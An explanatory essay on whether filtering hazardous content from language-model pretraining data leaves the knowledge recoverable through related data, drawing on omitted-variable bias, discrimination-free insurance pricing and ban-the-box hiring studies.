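# Does filtering hazardous content before training push the knowledge into proxies?

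## What does it mean to filter hazardous content, and what would a proxy be?

Pretraining data filtering is the practice of deleting certain text from the material that a language model learns from, before the model learns from it. Developers have used it against toxic language, and some now use it against hazardous knowledge: information or skill that would materially help someone cause serious harm, such as weapons-related biology or software exploitation. A model can't hand over what it never learned, or so the reasoning goes. But subjects overlap. A model that never reads a word about some dangerous technique still reads a great deal about the ordinary science around it, and may be able to work out part of what is missing. Anything left in the data that carries information about the deleted text is a proxy for it. (Statisticians have a related worry, omitted-variable bias, in which leaving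 a relevant variable out of a model shifts the coefficients of the variables correlated with it.)

Developers filter hazardous content from training data to make models less able to help people cause harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Safeguards matter most for open-weight models, because anyone can download, run and modify them and nobody can recall them. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes filtering as widely used in production models. It is hard to tell how well developers do it, because *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found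 no precise account in companies' publications of what they had deleted, how much, or how they had judged the result.

### How a model learns, and where a filter fits

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has to predict each token from the ones before it. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, write the probability of a whole text $x$ with tokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$ as

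$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1}).$$

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it assigns a higher probability to the tokens that come next in the training text. The model learns that Paris is the capital of France because that helps it predict sentences about France, and it learns virology in the same way. Developers have no list of facts from which they could remove virology, so at this stage they control what the model learns mainly by choosing its training text.

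Fine-tuning is further training done afterwards on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. In one kind, refusal training, the examples show the model declining harmful requests. This mostly changes what the model does with its knowledge. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish suppressing a capability from removing it. They class refusal training as suppression because a determined user can often still bring out the capability.

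Developers usually filter hazardous content with a document classifier, a small model that scores each document for how likely it is to be hazardous. They pick a threshold and delete every document that scores above it. O'Brien and colleagues added an earlier step that takes less computation. Their pipeline first checks each document for words on a blocklist, and only documents with two or more of those words go on to the classifier. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed the blocklist check and skipped the classifier, which kept the classifier's share of the computation under 1%.

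Two numbers describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that it deletes, and precision is the share of deleted documents that are hazardous. Suppose a collection of a million documents contains 1,000 hazardous ones, and the filter deletes 1,500 documents, 900 of which are hazardous. Its recall is 90% and its precision is 60%. The filter has removed 600 harmless documents, and the model is still trained on 100 hazardous ones. Lowering the threshold for deletion catches more of those 100 but also deletes more harmless documents.

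Real filters make both kinds of error. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of filters and guardrails, describes advertising copy for cannabis sweets that the pretraining filters let through, and how-to health information that annotators wanted to keep because removing it would harm people with the condition. A good score on a test set doesn't guarantee that a filter will work. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared several classifiers by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The best scored 0.96, and one that needs much less compute scored 0.94. But a model trained on data filtered by the two in sequence did slightly better on hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the synthetic documents in their test set differed too much from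 real web pages.

Filtering is harder when it works on whole documents, because an otherwise harmless page can contain one hazardous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore score individual tokens and hide only the hazardous passages from training.

### One example, two strategies

Suppose a developer wants a general assistant that can explain vaccines to a nurse and cell biology to a student but can't help anyone reconstruct a dangerous virus. The training data includes specialist papers on reconstructing such viruses, along with textbooks, news reports and encyclopedia articles about viruses. The work on dangerous viruses is the forget domain, the subject the safeguard should make the assistant know less about. Everything else, including vaccines and cell biology, is the retain domain.

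With pre-filtering, the developer runs the classifier over the collection, deletes the specialist papers and trains a model from scratch on the rest. If the finished model still contains too much hazardous knowledge, the developer has to adjust the filter and train again, which is expensive.

With excision, the developer lets the model read everything and takes the knowledge out later. One way is unlearning, which is further training of the finished model with two aims at once. The method that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, propose minimises

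$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

The forget term is small when the model's internal activity on hazardous text resembles that of a novice, and the retain term is small when its activity on ordinary text stays as it was. $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The other way is localisation, in which the developer steers what the model learns from the specialist papers into a chosen set of weights during training, then deletes those weights before release. Maiwald and colleagues point out that this can produce two models from one training run, with the complete one reserved for trusted users.

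If a model answers a question about the dangerous virus after that knowledge has been excised, the answer may draw on remnants of the papers it was trained on. A pre-filtered model was never trained on those papers (if the filter worked), so its answer must have come from somewhere else.

### Three things "pushed into proxies" could mean

One possibility is that the filter missed some of the hazardous text. In a harmless example, Radford and colleagues removed non-English web pages from GPT-2's training data and were surprised when the model could still translate French into English, though poorly. It scored 11.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while the best system trained without translated examples scored 33.5. A language detector then found about 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of training text. Much of it was presumably like the examples printed in the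 paper, in which an English page quotes a French phrase and then translates it. The filter missed this French because it judged each page as a whole, and these pages were in English.

The model may also infer the missing knowledge from related text that the developer kept (transfer from adjacent data). *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy example to show how this can happen. In the example, a cat is anything with ears, eyes and a tail; a tiger is a big, striped cat; and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. A developer who wants a model with no concept of a tiger can delete every mention of tigers, but has to keep "big" and "striped" because the definition of a zebra uses them. Everything needed to define a tiger therefore remains.

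An experiment with ordinary facts gives some idea of how this looks in a real model. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) took a body of Persian text and deleted every sentence that named both the subject and the object of a fact. The model still got many of the facts right in Persian. On the harder version of the test, it answered correctly in Persian for 30.1% of the facts it got wrong in English, which it was unlikely to have carried over from English. Some of these answers may be guesses, and some may come from direct statements of a fact that the deletion missed, such as sentences that refer to a person only as "she".

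Third, the model may get the knowledge at the time of use, from a search tool or the user's own prompt. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models biology questions along with a passage that contained the answer, and the models did well. They add that a person with access to the same search tool could have used it directly. The result reflects reading comprehension and is little evidence of what the weights hold.

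Only transfer from adjacent data is a proxy problem in the strict sense. Text the filter missed is itself hazardous material, and a filter with better recall would remove it. Knowledge fetched at the time of use doesn't come from the training data, so limiting it requires controls on prompts and tools. Transfer from adjacent data would remain even if the filter were perfect and the model had no internet access. Filtering can reduce it only by removing the adjacent data too, which removes part of the retain domain.

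These mechanisms are easy to confuse because an evaluator sees the same thing in each case, a model answering a question about a subject the developer had filtered out. The border between missed text and adjacent text also depends partly on where the developer set the threshold. A virology review that scores just under it could reasonably be classed as either hazardous or ordinary science. The tiger example also combines two of the mechanisms. If the model combines "cat", "big" and "striped" on its own, that is transfer from adjacent data. In the scenario that most concerns Shumailov and colleagues, a user types the definition of a tiger into the prompt and the model merely applies it. Siddiqui and colleagues cite that work for the claim that models can re-derive harmful information from benign data. That is fair as a statement of what could happen, but Shumailov and colleagues support the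 point with illustrations and no measurements.

An evaluator can partly separate the cases. Withholding search tools and helpful passages rules out knowledge fetched at the time of use. Searching the filtered collection for text that states the answer catches at least the most obvious text the filter missed. The remaining correct answers come from either transfer from adjacent data or luck, and luck matters a good deal.

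### Facts, tasks and the WMDP benchmark

Most experiments in this field measure hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, which Li and colleagues published in 2024. Its multiple-choice questions have four options each, so a model that guesses at random scores 25%. Li and colleagues reported 4,157 questions. The version in current use has 3,668, according to the unlearning paper *ICCU* (2026), with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

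The "proxy" in the name means that the questions are a stand-in test, not that they involve correlated training data. Publishing a list of dangerous questions would be dangerous, so the questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, and experts removed anything sensitive. A test of whether this substitution works used 122 biology questions that had been withheld as too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

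That is decent evidence, but it comes from unlearned models, and filtered models could behave differently. The test works only if knowledge of the neighbouring material goes together with knowledge of the hazard itself. A filter aimed at the material behind the test might break that link and lower the score more than it lowers the danger. This concern applies to the filter that O'Brien and colleagues built, because they drew up its blocklist from the collection of papers that accompanies WMDP's biology questions.

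The multiple-choice format is also a problem. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so they kept only the 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone. They also built a 1,076-question version that never shows the model the options together. Its score depends on the probability the model assigns to each answer separately.

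Even a perfect version of WMDP would test only knowledge of facts, and a model can know the facts without being able to complete a task, just as a person can pass a written exam on car engines without being able to repair one. Li and colleagues note that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to put the pieces together in the right order. This matters for proxies because working out deleted knowledge from related facts also requires putting pieces together, and a test of recall may not detect that ability.

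### Teach the model or shelter it?

An early argument against relying on filters came from Jeff Wu, joint first author of the GPT-2 paper. Wu's 2021 essay *Filtering vs finetuning* is about racist text, not weapons. Wu argues that if a developer deletes every racist document and a user then asks for an essay defending a racist thesis, the model's ability to write it depends on how well it generalises from the essays it has seen. The alternative is to keep the documents, use pretraining to teach the model knowledge, and use fine-tuning to teach it to argue against the thesis. Wu compares this to teaching a child about racism and how to combat it instead of sheltering them from it, but calls the analogy "very imperfect".

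Wu also predicts that filtering will work less well as models improve, because a model that generalises better can infer the intent behind a racist essay without having seen similar ones. Fine-tuning should work better, because the model will need fewer examples to learn the values its developers want to teach it. Wu concedes that fine-tuning is harder to do, expresses no strong opinion on what developers should do right away, and discloses having worked on fine-tuning professionally.

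O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the argument holds for propensities, such as a readiness to produce toxic text, but not for knowledge of precise scientific facts, which a model can only get from a small number of documents. Rathi and Radford tested one part of the argument, that a model must know a subject before it can learn to handle it properly. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary ones. Models that had never seen the medical tokens refused health questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. Models whose training data had been filtered by whole documents refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. So ignorance of a subject need not prevent refusal training from working, although it may if the filter is crude.

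That result doesn't affect Wu's prediction about generalisation, which is the part relevant to proxies. If a developer deletes the hazardous text well and the model has no outside help, how much of the missing knowledge can it still work out from the remaining training data? Would an audit, a structured attempt to find out what the model can do, reveal that knowledge?

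## What happens to a statistical model when a variable is left out?

Statisticians can exactly answer a simpler version of this question, where the model is a formula that predicts a number and one column of its data is removed. Suppose a health insurer predicts what each customer will cost next year from the customer's age and the number of prescriptions they filled last year. Older people cost more and fill more prescriptions. If the law then forbids the insurer to use age, the insurer deletes the age column and fits the formula again. The new formula assigns a higher cost to each prescription than the old one did, because a customer with many prescriptions is probably older.

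### Where the missing effect goes

Write $Y$ for cost, $X$ for prescriptions and $Z$ for age, each measured as a difference from its average, and suppose that the true relationship is

$$Y=\beta X+\gamma Z+e.$$

Here $\beta$ is the extra cost that goes with one more unit of $X$ among people of the same age, $\gamma$ is the extra cost that goes with one more unit of age among people with the same prescriptions, and $e$ is everything else, which we take to be uncorrelated with both. A regression on $X$ and $Z$ together will find $\beta$ and $\gamma$, given enough data. To see what a regression on $X$ alone finds, split age into a part that prescriptions predict and a part that they don't:

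$$Z=\delta X+v.$$

$\delta$ is the slope from regressing $Z$ on $X$, and $v$ is uncorrelated with $X$. Putting this into the first equation gives

$$Y=(\beta+\gamma\delta)X+(\gamma v+e).$$

The terms in the last bracket are uncorrelated with $X$, so they act as noise and the regression gives a slope of $\beta+\gamma\delta$. The extra $\gamma\delta$ is the omitted-variable bias. Economists call the regression with $Z$ the long regression and the one without it the short regression.

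The bias is zero in two cases. If $\gamma=0$, age makes no difference to cost among people with the same prescriptions, so the slope on prescriptions has no age effect to include. If $\delta=0$, prescriptions don't rise or fall with age, so they can't act as a proxy for it.

Suppose $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=2$, and $X$ and $Z$ each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.4. Because both variances are 1, $\delta$ equals the correlation, so the short slope is $1+2\times0.4=1.8$. If cost is measured in units of $100, an insurer that knew its customers' ages would add $100 for each extra unit of prescriptions, and one that had deleted the ages would add $180.

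Besides the slope, we can measure how much of age's contribution the short regression recovers. In the full model, the term $\gamma Z$ has variance 4. The part that prescriptions predict, $\gamma\delta X$, has variance 0.64, or 16% of the total, and the other 3.36 is added to the noise. This share is always the square of the correlation between age and prescriptions. At a correlation of 0.4, the short regression therefore loses most of age's contribution. At a correlation of 0.9, the short slope is 2.8 and the regression recovers 81% of the contribution.

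The slope can be misleading about how much of age's contribution prescriptions recover. Suppose the correlation were −0.4, so that older customers filled fewer prescriptions. The short slope would be 0.2, because the proxy effect and the real effect of prescriptions would have opposite signs and nearly cancel. Anyone reading the formula would conclude that prescriptions hardly matter, but they would still recover 16% of age's contribution.

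"Bias" is also a slightly unfair word here, because the slope of 1.8 gives the best straight-line prediction of cost from prescriptions alone, and any procedure that rewards accurate prediction will arrive at it. The slope is wrong as an estimate of how prescriptions affect cost at a given age.

### Many weak proxies

One proxy with a correlation of 0.4 doesn't look like much of a threat. But real datasets have many columns, and an insurer might also know how long each customer has lived at the same address, whether they have a landline, what their first name is, and so on. Suppose there are $k$ such proxies, each with a correlation of $r$ with age, and suppose that their errors are independent once age is given (a customer with an unusually old-fashioned name for their age is no more likely than anyone else to have a landline). Together they recover a share

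$$R^2=\frac{k\,r^2}{1+(k-1)\,r^2}$$

of the variance that age contributed. This works for the same reason that averaging many poor thermometers gives a good temperature: every proxy contains the same signal about age, and the errors tend to cancel.

| Proxies, each with correlation 0.4 | Share of age's contribution recovered | Shift in the slope on each proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 66% | 0.33 |
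| 50 | 90% | 0.09 |

The last column shows why a rebuilt variable is hard to detect. With one proxy, a slope that should be 1 comes out as 1.8, which an analyst who knew roughly what to expect would notice. With fifty, each slope is off by less than a tenth, yet the model has recovered nearly all of the age information. Checking the proxies one at a time doesn't help, since none has a correlation with age above 0.4.

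A useful definition of a proxy therefore has to cover combinations of columns. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) defines proxy use as a part of a model's behaviour that correlates closely with the protected attribute and also influences the model's output. In the example with fifty proxies, the sum of the fifty shifts correlates with age at about 0.95.

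The 90% figure for fifty weak proxies depends heavily on the assumption that their errors are independent. If the errors of each pair of proxies have a correlation of even 0.2, ten proxies recover about 40% instead of 66%, and adding more can't raise that above 49%, because shared errors don't average out. For example, someone who lives like a much older person may well have the landline, the long tenancy and the old-fashioned tastes all at once.

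### Put the variable in, then hold it still

Deleting the proxies too solves the problem, but it makes the model less accurate, because prescriptions help predict cost even among people of the same age. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a better method. Their examples of forbidden characteristics are race, gender and age, and their examples of contentious proxies are postcodes and credit scores.

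The method first fits the long regression, which includes the forbidden variable, so that each slope reflects its own variable's contribution. It then makes predictions with the forbidden variable set to its average for everyone. In the running example, the first step gives $Y=1X+2Z$. The second replaces $Z$ with its average, which is 0, and leaves a prediction of $1X$, so the slope on prescriptions is back to 1. Two customers with the same prescriptions get the same price whatever their ages, and a customer with more prescriptions pays extra only for the prescriptions.

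Pope and Sydnor say that, compared with banning the contentious variables outright, their method removes proxy effects while keeping predictive accuracy. The table makes this comparison for the example. It gives the variance in cost that each approach fails to predict, excluding the noise $e$, which none of them can predict.

| Approach | Slope on $X$ | Unpredicted variance, correlation 0.4 | Unpredicted variance, correlation 0.9 |
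|---|---|---|---|
| Use both variables | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete $Z$ | 1.8 or 2.8 | 3.36 | 0.76 |
| Fit with $Z$, then fix it at its average | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Delete both | none | 6.6 | 8.6 |

Fixing age at its average does much better than deleting both variables. It does worse than deleting age alone, by 0.64 at the lower correlation and 3.24 at the higher one, which are exactly the amounts that prescriptions had recovered. This loss is unavoidable because some of the short regression's accuracy came from using prescriptions to estimate people's ages, and any method that prevents this loses that accuracy.

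### Smokers, women and insurance prices

Actuaries have worked out the same idea in more detail, partly because EU law requires insurers to set prices without regard to gender. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) begins with an invented portfolio of 589 people. Women make up 85% of the smokers but only 30% of the non-smokers, and women claim more often than men in both groups. The table gives claims per person.

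| | Women | Men | Gender ignored | Gender averaged out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.241 | 0.167 | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 0.214 | 0.159 | 0.176 | 0.184 |

An insurer that ignores gender divides the smokers' 36 claims by the 157 smokers and gets 0.229. The calculation never mentions gender, but gender is in it all the same, because 0.229 is the women's rate and the men's rate averaged with weights of 85% and 15%. In general, for any forbidden variable $Z$,

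$$E[Y\mid X]=\sum_z E[Y\mid X,Z=z]\;P(z\mid X).$$

The left side is the average cost of people with characteristics $X$, which Lindholm and colleagues call the unawareness price. The right side has a guess about $Z$ built into it, in the term $P(z\mid X)$. To get rid of the guess they replace that term with the make-up of the whole portfolio:

$$h(X)=\sum_z E[Y\mid X,Z=z]\;P(z).$$

The prices for smokers and non-smokers now both weight the women's rate at 45% and the men's rate at 55%. The price for smokers falls to 0.200 and the price for non-smokers rises to 0.184. The gap between them shrinks from 0.053 to 0.016, so about 70% of the original gap came from women's higher rates rather than from smoking.

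Lindholm and colleagues describe Pope and Sydnor's procedure as "essentially the same" as theirs. In a linear model the two procedures give identical answers. They can differ if the forbidden variable interacts with the others, because the prediction for an average person isn't generally the average of the predictions. In that case, the sum above is the one to use. Lindholm and colleagues also add a probabilistic justification and a correction for a problem that they say earlier work missed. In the example, the new prices cover 110.77 claims, but the portfolio produces 112. The insurer can close the gap by weighting women at 48.3% instead of 44.8%.

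After gender is averaged out, women still pay slightly more than men on average, because more of them smoke and smokers are still charged more. The method stops the insurer from using smoking as a clue to gender, which is a narrower aim than equal outcomes. It also doesn't always help the group one might expect. If most smokers were men, ignoring gender would make the insurer underestimate the cost of smoking (the case of the negative correlation above), and averaging gender out would raise the price for smokers.

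### Flexible learners

So far the model has been a straight line or a table of averages, which raises the question of whether a neural network behaves any differently. The equation for $E[Y\mid X]$ contains no assumption about the kind of model. A learner that is flexible enough, has enough data and minimises squared error will approach $E[Y\mid X]$ whatever its internal design, and in the running example that is

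$$E[Y\mid X]=\beta X+\gamma\,E[Z\mid X].$$

The learner ends up using the best available estimate of $Z$, even though estimating $Z$ was not part of its task and the estimate never appears as a separate quantity.

Lindholm and colleagues show that a small neural network can use smoking as a proxy for gender when gender is left out. They simulated 100,000 health insurance customers. Women made up 45% of the customers and 80% of the smokers. One of the three kinds of claim was for childbirth, which only affected women between 20 and 40 and did not depend on smoking. Networks trained on age, smoking and gender reproduced this pattern well. A network of the same design trained without gender predicted higher childbirth costs for smokers, because smokers were more often women.

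Flexibility also changes one of the two safe cases. For a linear regression, $\delta=0$ is enough. But suppose $X$ is standard normal and $Z=X^2-1$, so that $Z$ is high when $X$ is either very high or very low. The correlation is zero, so a linear regression on $X$ recovers none of what $Z$ contributed, while a flexible learner recovers all of it. The safe condition for a flexible learner is that the average value of $Z$ doesn't depend on $X$, which a table of correlations can't establish.

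Even a strong connection between the omitted variable and the one that remains doesn't guarantee bias, because the remaining variable also has to help predict the omitted one. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the omitted variable completely determines the remaining one and there is still no bias. In the notation used here, let $Z$ be normally distributed around zero, let $X=Z^2$, and let $Y=\theta X+Z$. Someone who knows that $X$ is 4 can't tell whether $Z$ is 2 or −2, so their best guess for $Z$ is zero, just as it would be if they didn't know $X$.

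*Long Story Short* is mainly about a different problem, which is what an analyst can say when nobody has measured $Z$. Its formula applies to flexible models as well as straight lines, and for the simple case of one remaining variable it bounds the bias by

$$|\text{bias}|\le \rho\,\sqrt{R_Y^2\cdot\frac{R_X^2}{1-R_X^2}}\;S.$$

$R_X^2$ is the share of the variation in $X$ that the omitted variable explains. $R_Y^2$ is the share it explains of the variation in $Y$ that the short regression leaves unexplained. $\rho$, which is at most 1, measures how systematically the resulting errors vary together. It is zero in the example with $X=Z^2$. $S$ is the spread of the unexplained part of $Y$ divided by the spread of $X$, and can be calculated directly from the data.

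Suppose the noise $e$ in the running example has variance 1, and the insurer never recorded ages but is confident that age explains at most 16% of the variation in prescriptions. If it assumes the worst about everything else, the bound on the bias is 0.91. The short slope was 1.8, so the true slope is between 0.89 and 2.71. That range is wide, but it contains the correct value of 1 and excludes 0, which would mean prescriptions have no effect. If the insurer can also cap $R_Y^2$ at its true value of 77%, the bound tightens to the actual bias of 0.8.

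The weak point is the 16% figure, because no amount of data on $X$ and $Y$ can justify confidence in it. Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest judging it by comparison with variables the analyst did measure, for instance by asking whether the missing variable could plausibly be stronger than income. This is a reasonable way to constrain what is still a guess.

*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) extends these bounds to language models. The omitted variables are facts about a text that the model's numerical representation fails to capture, such as who wrote it. The paper bounds how much worse the model may do on texts from a new source than a standard estimate suggests. It does not bound how much a model can reconstruct after documents are removed from its training data.

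### When adding a missing variable makes things worse

Adding some of the missing variables to a model, but not all of them, may increase the bias or decrease it, and the analyst usually can't know which. The political scientist Kevin Clarke therefore argued in *The Phantom Menace* (2005) that analysts should not always put back as many missing variables as possible. Lenz and Sahn (2020) quote his warning in the supporting information to *Achieving Statistical Significance with Control Variables and without Transparency*.

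Adding one more variable to the running example shows this. Suppose that some customers look after their health more carefully than others. Careful people fill more prescriptions (a correlation of 0.4), cost less (a coefficient of −2), and are no older or younger than anyone else. If the insurer has recorded neither age nor carefulness, the slope on prescriptions is $1+0.8-0.8=1$, which is correct only because the two biases happen to cancel. If the insurer then adds everyone's age to the regression, the bias from age disappears, nothing offsets the bias from carefulness, and the slope falls to 0.05. An analyst would now wrongly conclude that prescriptions make almost no difference.

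The slope falls to 0.05 rather than 0.2 because of bias amplification. Age accounts for 16% of the variation in prescriptions, so once age is in the regression, only the other 84% is available for estimating the slope. Carefulness explains a larger share of that remaining variation, so its bias grows from 0.8 to $0.8/0.84=0.95$. *The Mechanics of Omitted Variable Bias* (Steiner and Kim, 2016) works out when amplification can outweigh the benefit of adding a variable, even if all the biases point the same way. This takes a variable very closely tied to $X$. At a correlation of 0.9, adding a variable responsible for 81% of the bias multiplies the remaining 19% by about 5.3, which leaves the total bias roughly unchanged. At a correlation of 0.1, the remaining bias would have to be about a hundred times larger than the bias removed for amplification to outweigh the benefit.

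A side dispute concerned precision. Clarke had claimed that adding a control can only increase a coefficient's variance or leave it unchanged. Vance and Ritter (2012), in *The Phantom Menace of Omitted Variables*, objected that it can also reduce the variance, especially when the control is weakly correlated with the variable of interest. Clarke (2012), in *More Phantom Than Menace*, replied that this is unlikely in practice and not worth the trade-offs. In the running example without carefulness, again with noise of variance 1, the effect depends on the correlation. Adding age cuts the variance of the slope by nearly three quarters at a correlation of 0.4 and triples it at 0.9.

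Clarke's point seriously damages the remedy if the aim is to learn the true effect of prescriptions, since a slope of 0.05 is badly wrong. If the aim is only to stop prescriptions from standing in for age, the remedy works, although prescriptions now stand in for carefulness more strongly than before. Lindholm and colleagues say that their formula needs no causal assumptions to separate prices from gender, although reading the result as the causal effect of smoking does need them. Clarke's argument also doesn't support simply deleting the variable. The slope of 1 in the regression without age looked free of proxy effects because two of them cancelled, and prescriptions still carried information about both age and carefulness.

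### What the remedy needs

This approach is awkward because an insurer that wants to make sure it isn't using gender has to record gender. If it deletes that column at the start, it can't correct for gender later. Lindholm and colleagues note that insurers may be able to get data on gender, but that customers would find questions about religion or sexual orientation intrusive and might not answer them truthfully. In an *Iowa Law Review* article on proxy discrimination by AI systems, Prince and Schwarcz's options for regulators include a duty to collect data on protected characteristics and a duty to use models that isolate the predictive power of the other variables. The second duty would be hard to meet without something like the first.

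The labels also have to be accurate. Steiner and Kim give a formula for the effect of errors in them. Suppose a quarter of the variation in the recorded ages is random error. At a correlation of 0.4, the slope on prescriptions is 1.23, much better than the 1.8 without ages. At a correlation of 0.9, it is 2.15, compared with 2.8 without ages, so nearly two thirds of the bias remains. Imperfect labels therefore remove the smallest share of the bias when the proxy is strongest, which is when the remedy matters most.

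Missing labels are easier to deal with than wrong ones. In *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) design a neural network that takes only the permitted variables as input. It produces a separate price for each value of the protected variable and learns to predict that value where it is missing. On synthetic data, it did much better than a network trained only on customers with complete records, and the advantage was greater when more labels were missing. It still needs labels for some customers.

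Finally, the model has to represent the forbidden variable's effect correctly. Lindholm and colleagues also fitted their simulated portfolio with a simpler model in which gender had the same proportional effect at every age. That model can't represent a cost that falls only on women between 20 and 40, and its prices approximated the true ones poorly. They correctly stress that averaging out gender still gives prices free of proxy discrimination within the chosen model, but the guarantee doesn't extend beyond that model. If the fitted term for $Z$ captures only part of $Z$'s effect, the remaining variables can absorb the rest, much as they do when the labels are noisy.

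Some data can't support any such model. One of their examples is an insurer that uses education as a rating factor, with "girls' college" as a category. No man in the data went to a girls' college, so the data contain no cost for such a man and there is nothing to average. If the data also include boys' colleges, no choice of weights solves the problem. Their simple solution is to drop the education variable.

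## What happens in practice when a sensitive attribute is removed?

The formulas in the insurance examples used every remaining clue about the missing variable exactly as much as it improved their predictions. But people may rely on a clue much more than the data justify, or ignore it, and a real lender's model may never learn to use it. Economists have studied this closely in American hiring. Many employers ask job applicants to tick a box if they have a criminal conviction, and often turn away those who tick it. "Ban the box" laws remove the question from the application so that applicants with records can meet an employer before the subject comes up. *Ban-the-Box Laws* (Kaestner and Wang, 2024) cites a count of 37 states and 150 cities and counties with some version of the policy. Supporters also expected the laws to narrow racial gaps in employment, because Black men are more likely to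 have a record.

### Fifteen thousand invented applicants

The laws hid criminal records but left applicants' names on the form, and names often suggest race. Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested whether employers would use race to guess at records. They sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after the laws took effect in 2015. The applications went out in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name. They randomly chose which applicants had a felony conviction. The jobs were entry-level, mostly at shop and restaurant chains.

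Before ban-the-box laws removed the question from job applications, employers that asked about criminal records called back 8.2% of applicants with a record and 13.4% of those without one. Race made little difference at these employers, with white applicants getting 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants. After the question was removed, white applicants got 43% more. The table uses the rates in J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, a summary by a research network that promotes field experiments.

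| Employers that removed the box | Black applicants called back | White applicants called back | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 10.7% | 11.5% | 0.8 |
| After the law | 10.4% | 14.8% | 4.4 |

The overall callback rate for Black applicants looks almost unchanged because those without records lost many callbacks while those with records gained some. White applicants with records gained far more, as if employers now assumed that no white applicant had a record.

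Hiring could have changed for some other reason during those months, so Agan and Starr used employers that had never asked about records as a comparison, because the laws didn't change their forms. They subtracted any change in the racial gap at those employers from the change at employers that had removed the box, which left an increase of about four percentage points.

Employers used race in this way because the laws only delayed their access to criminal records and didn't make them care less about convictions. New Jersey let them check records after the first interview, and New York City after a conditional job offer. An employer who intends to reject anyone with a conviction would waste time interviewing such an applicant, so they have a reason to guess early from the information still on the application form. Economists call it statistical discrimination when someone treats a person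 according to beliefs about that person's group. American law forbids it in hiring, even if the belief is accurate, but the ban is hard to enforce.

Employers' belief was probably inaccurate here. The working version of the study, Agan and Starr's *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), cites an estimate that 25% of Black Americans and 6% of other Americans have a felony conviction, a difference of 19 percentage points. A record lowered an applicant's callback rate by 5.2 percentage points. If employers had applied that penalty in proportion to the real difference, the racial gap in callbacks would have grown by about one point. It grew by 3.6 points in the table, which would require employers to believe the difference was around 70 points. This calculation is crude because the conviction rates aren't specific to young men applying for shop jobs, but it supports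 Agan and Starr's conclusion that employers were relying on an exaggerated idea of racial differences.

Agan and Starr also randomly gave some applicants a GED, a certificate for people who didn't finish high school, instead of a diploma. According to J-PAL, a GED predicts a criminal record much better than race does, yet it had no effect on callbacks. A regression fitted to real conviction data would have put most of the weight on the GED. The employers' behaviour therefore shows that people will replace a missing attribute with a proxy, but not that they choose the best predictor.

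### From callbacks to jobs

Studies that use invented applicants can measure callbacks but not hiring. Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"*, looked at employment instead. They used data from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey, for 2004 to 2014, and estimated the policy's effect using differences in when places adopted it. They focused on men aged 25 to 34 without college degrees, the group most likely to have been in prison recently. After a ban, Black men in this group were 3.4 percentage points less likely to have a job, a fall of 5.1%. The estimate for Hispanic men was a fall of 2.3 percentage points, with weaker statistical evidence.

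Some of the details fit statistical discrimination. The effect on Black men was smaller where they made up more of the population, perhaps because employers there can't fill their vacancies while avoiding the whole group. It was larger when national unemployment was high and employers could be choosier. Older Black men without degrees, who are less likely to have left prison recently, became more likely to have jobs. If employers had simply wanted fewer Black workers, they would have had no reason to hire more of the older ones.

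Later work makes the employment result much less secure. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, a US Census Bureau working paper, corrected mistakes in the record of which laws applied where. The estimates from the Current Population Survey stayed about the same, but those from the much larger American Community Survey no longer showed a detectable effect. The difference between the two surveys' estimates was statistically significant. Doleac and Hansen had distrusted the larger survey because its employment questions changed in 2008. They did find a negative effect when they used only its data from 2008 on, but the corrected data undermine that finding.

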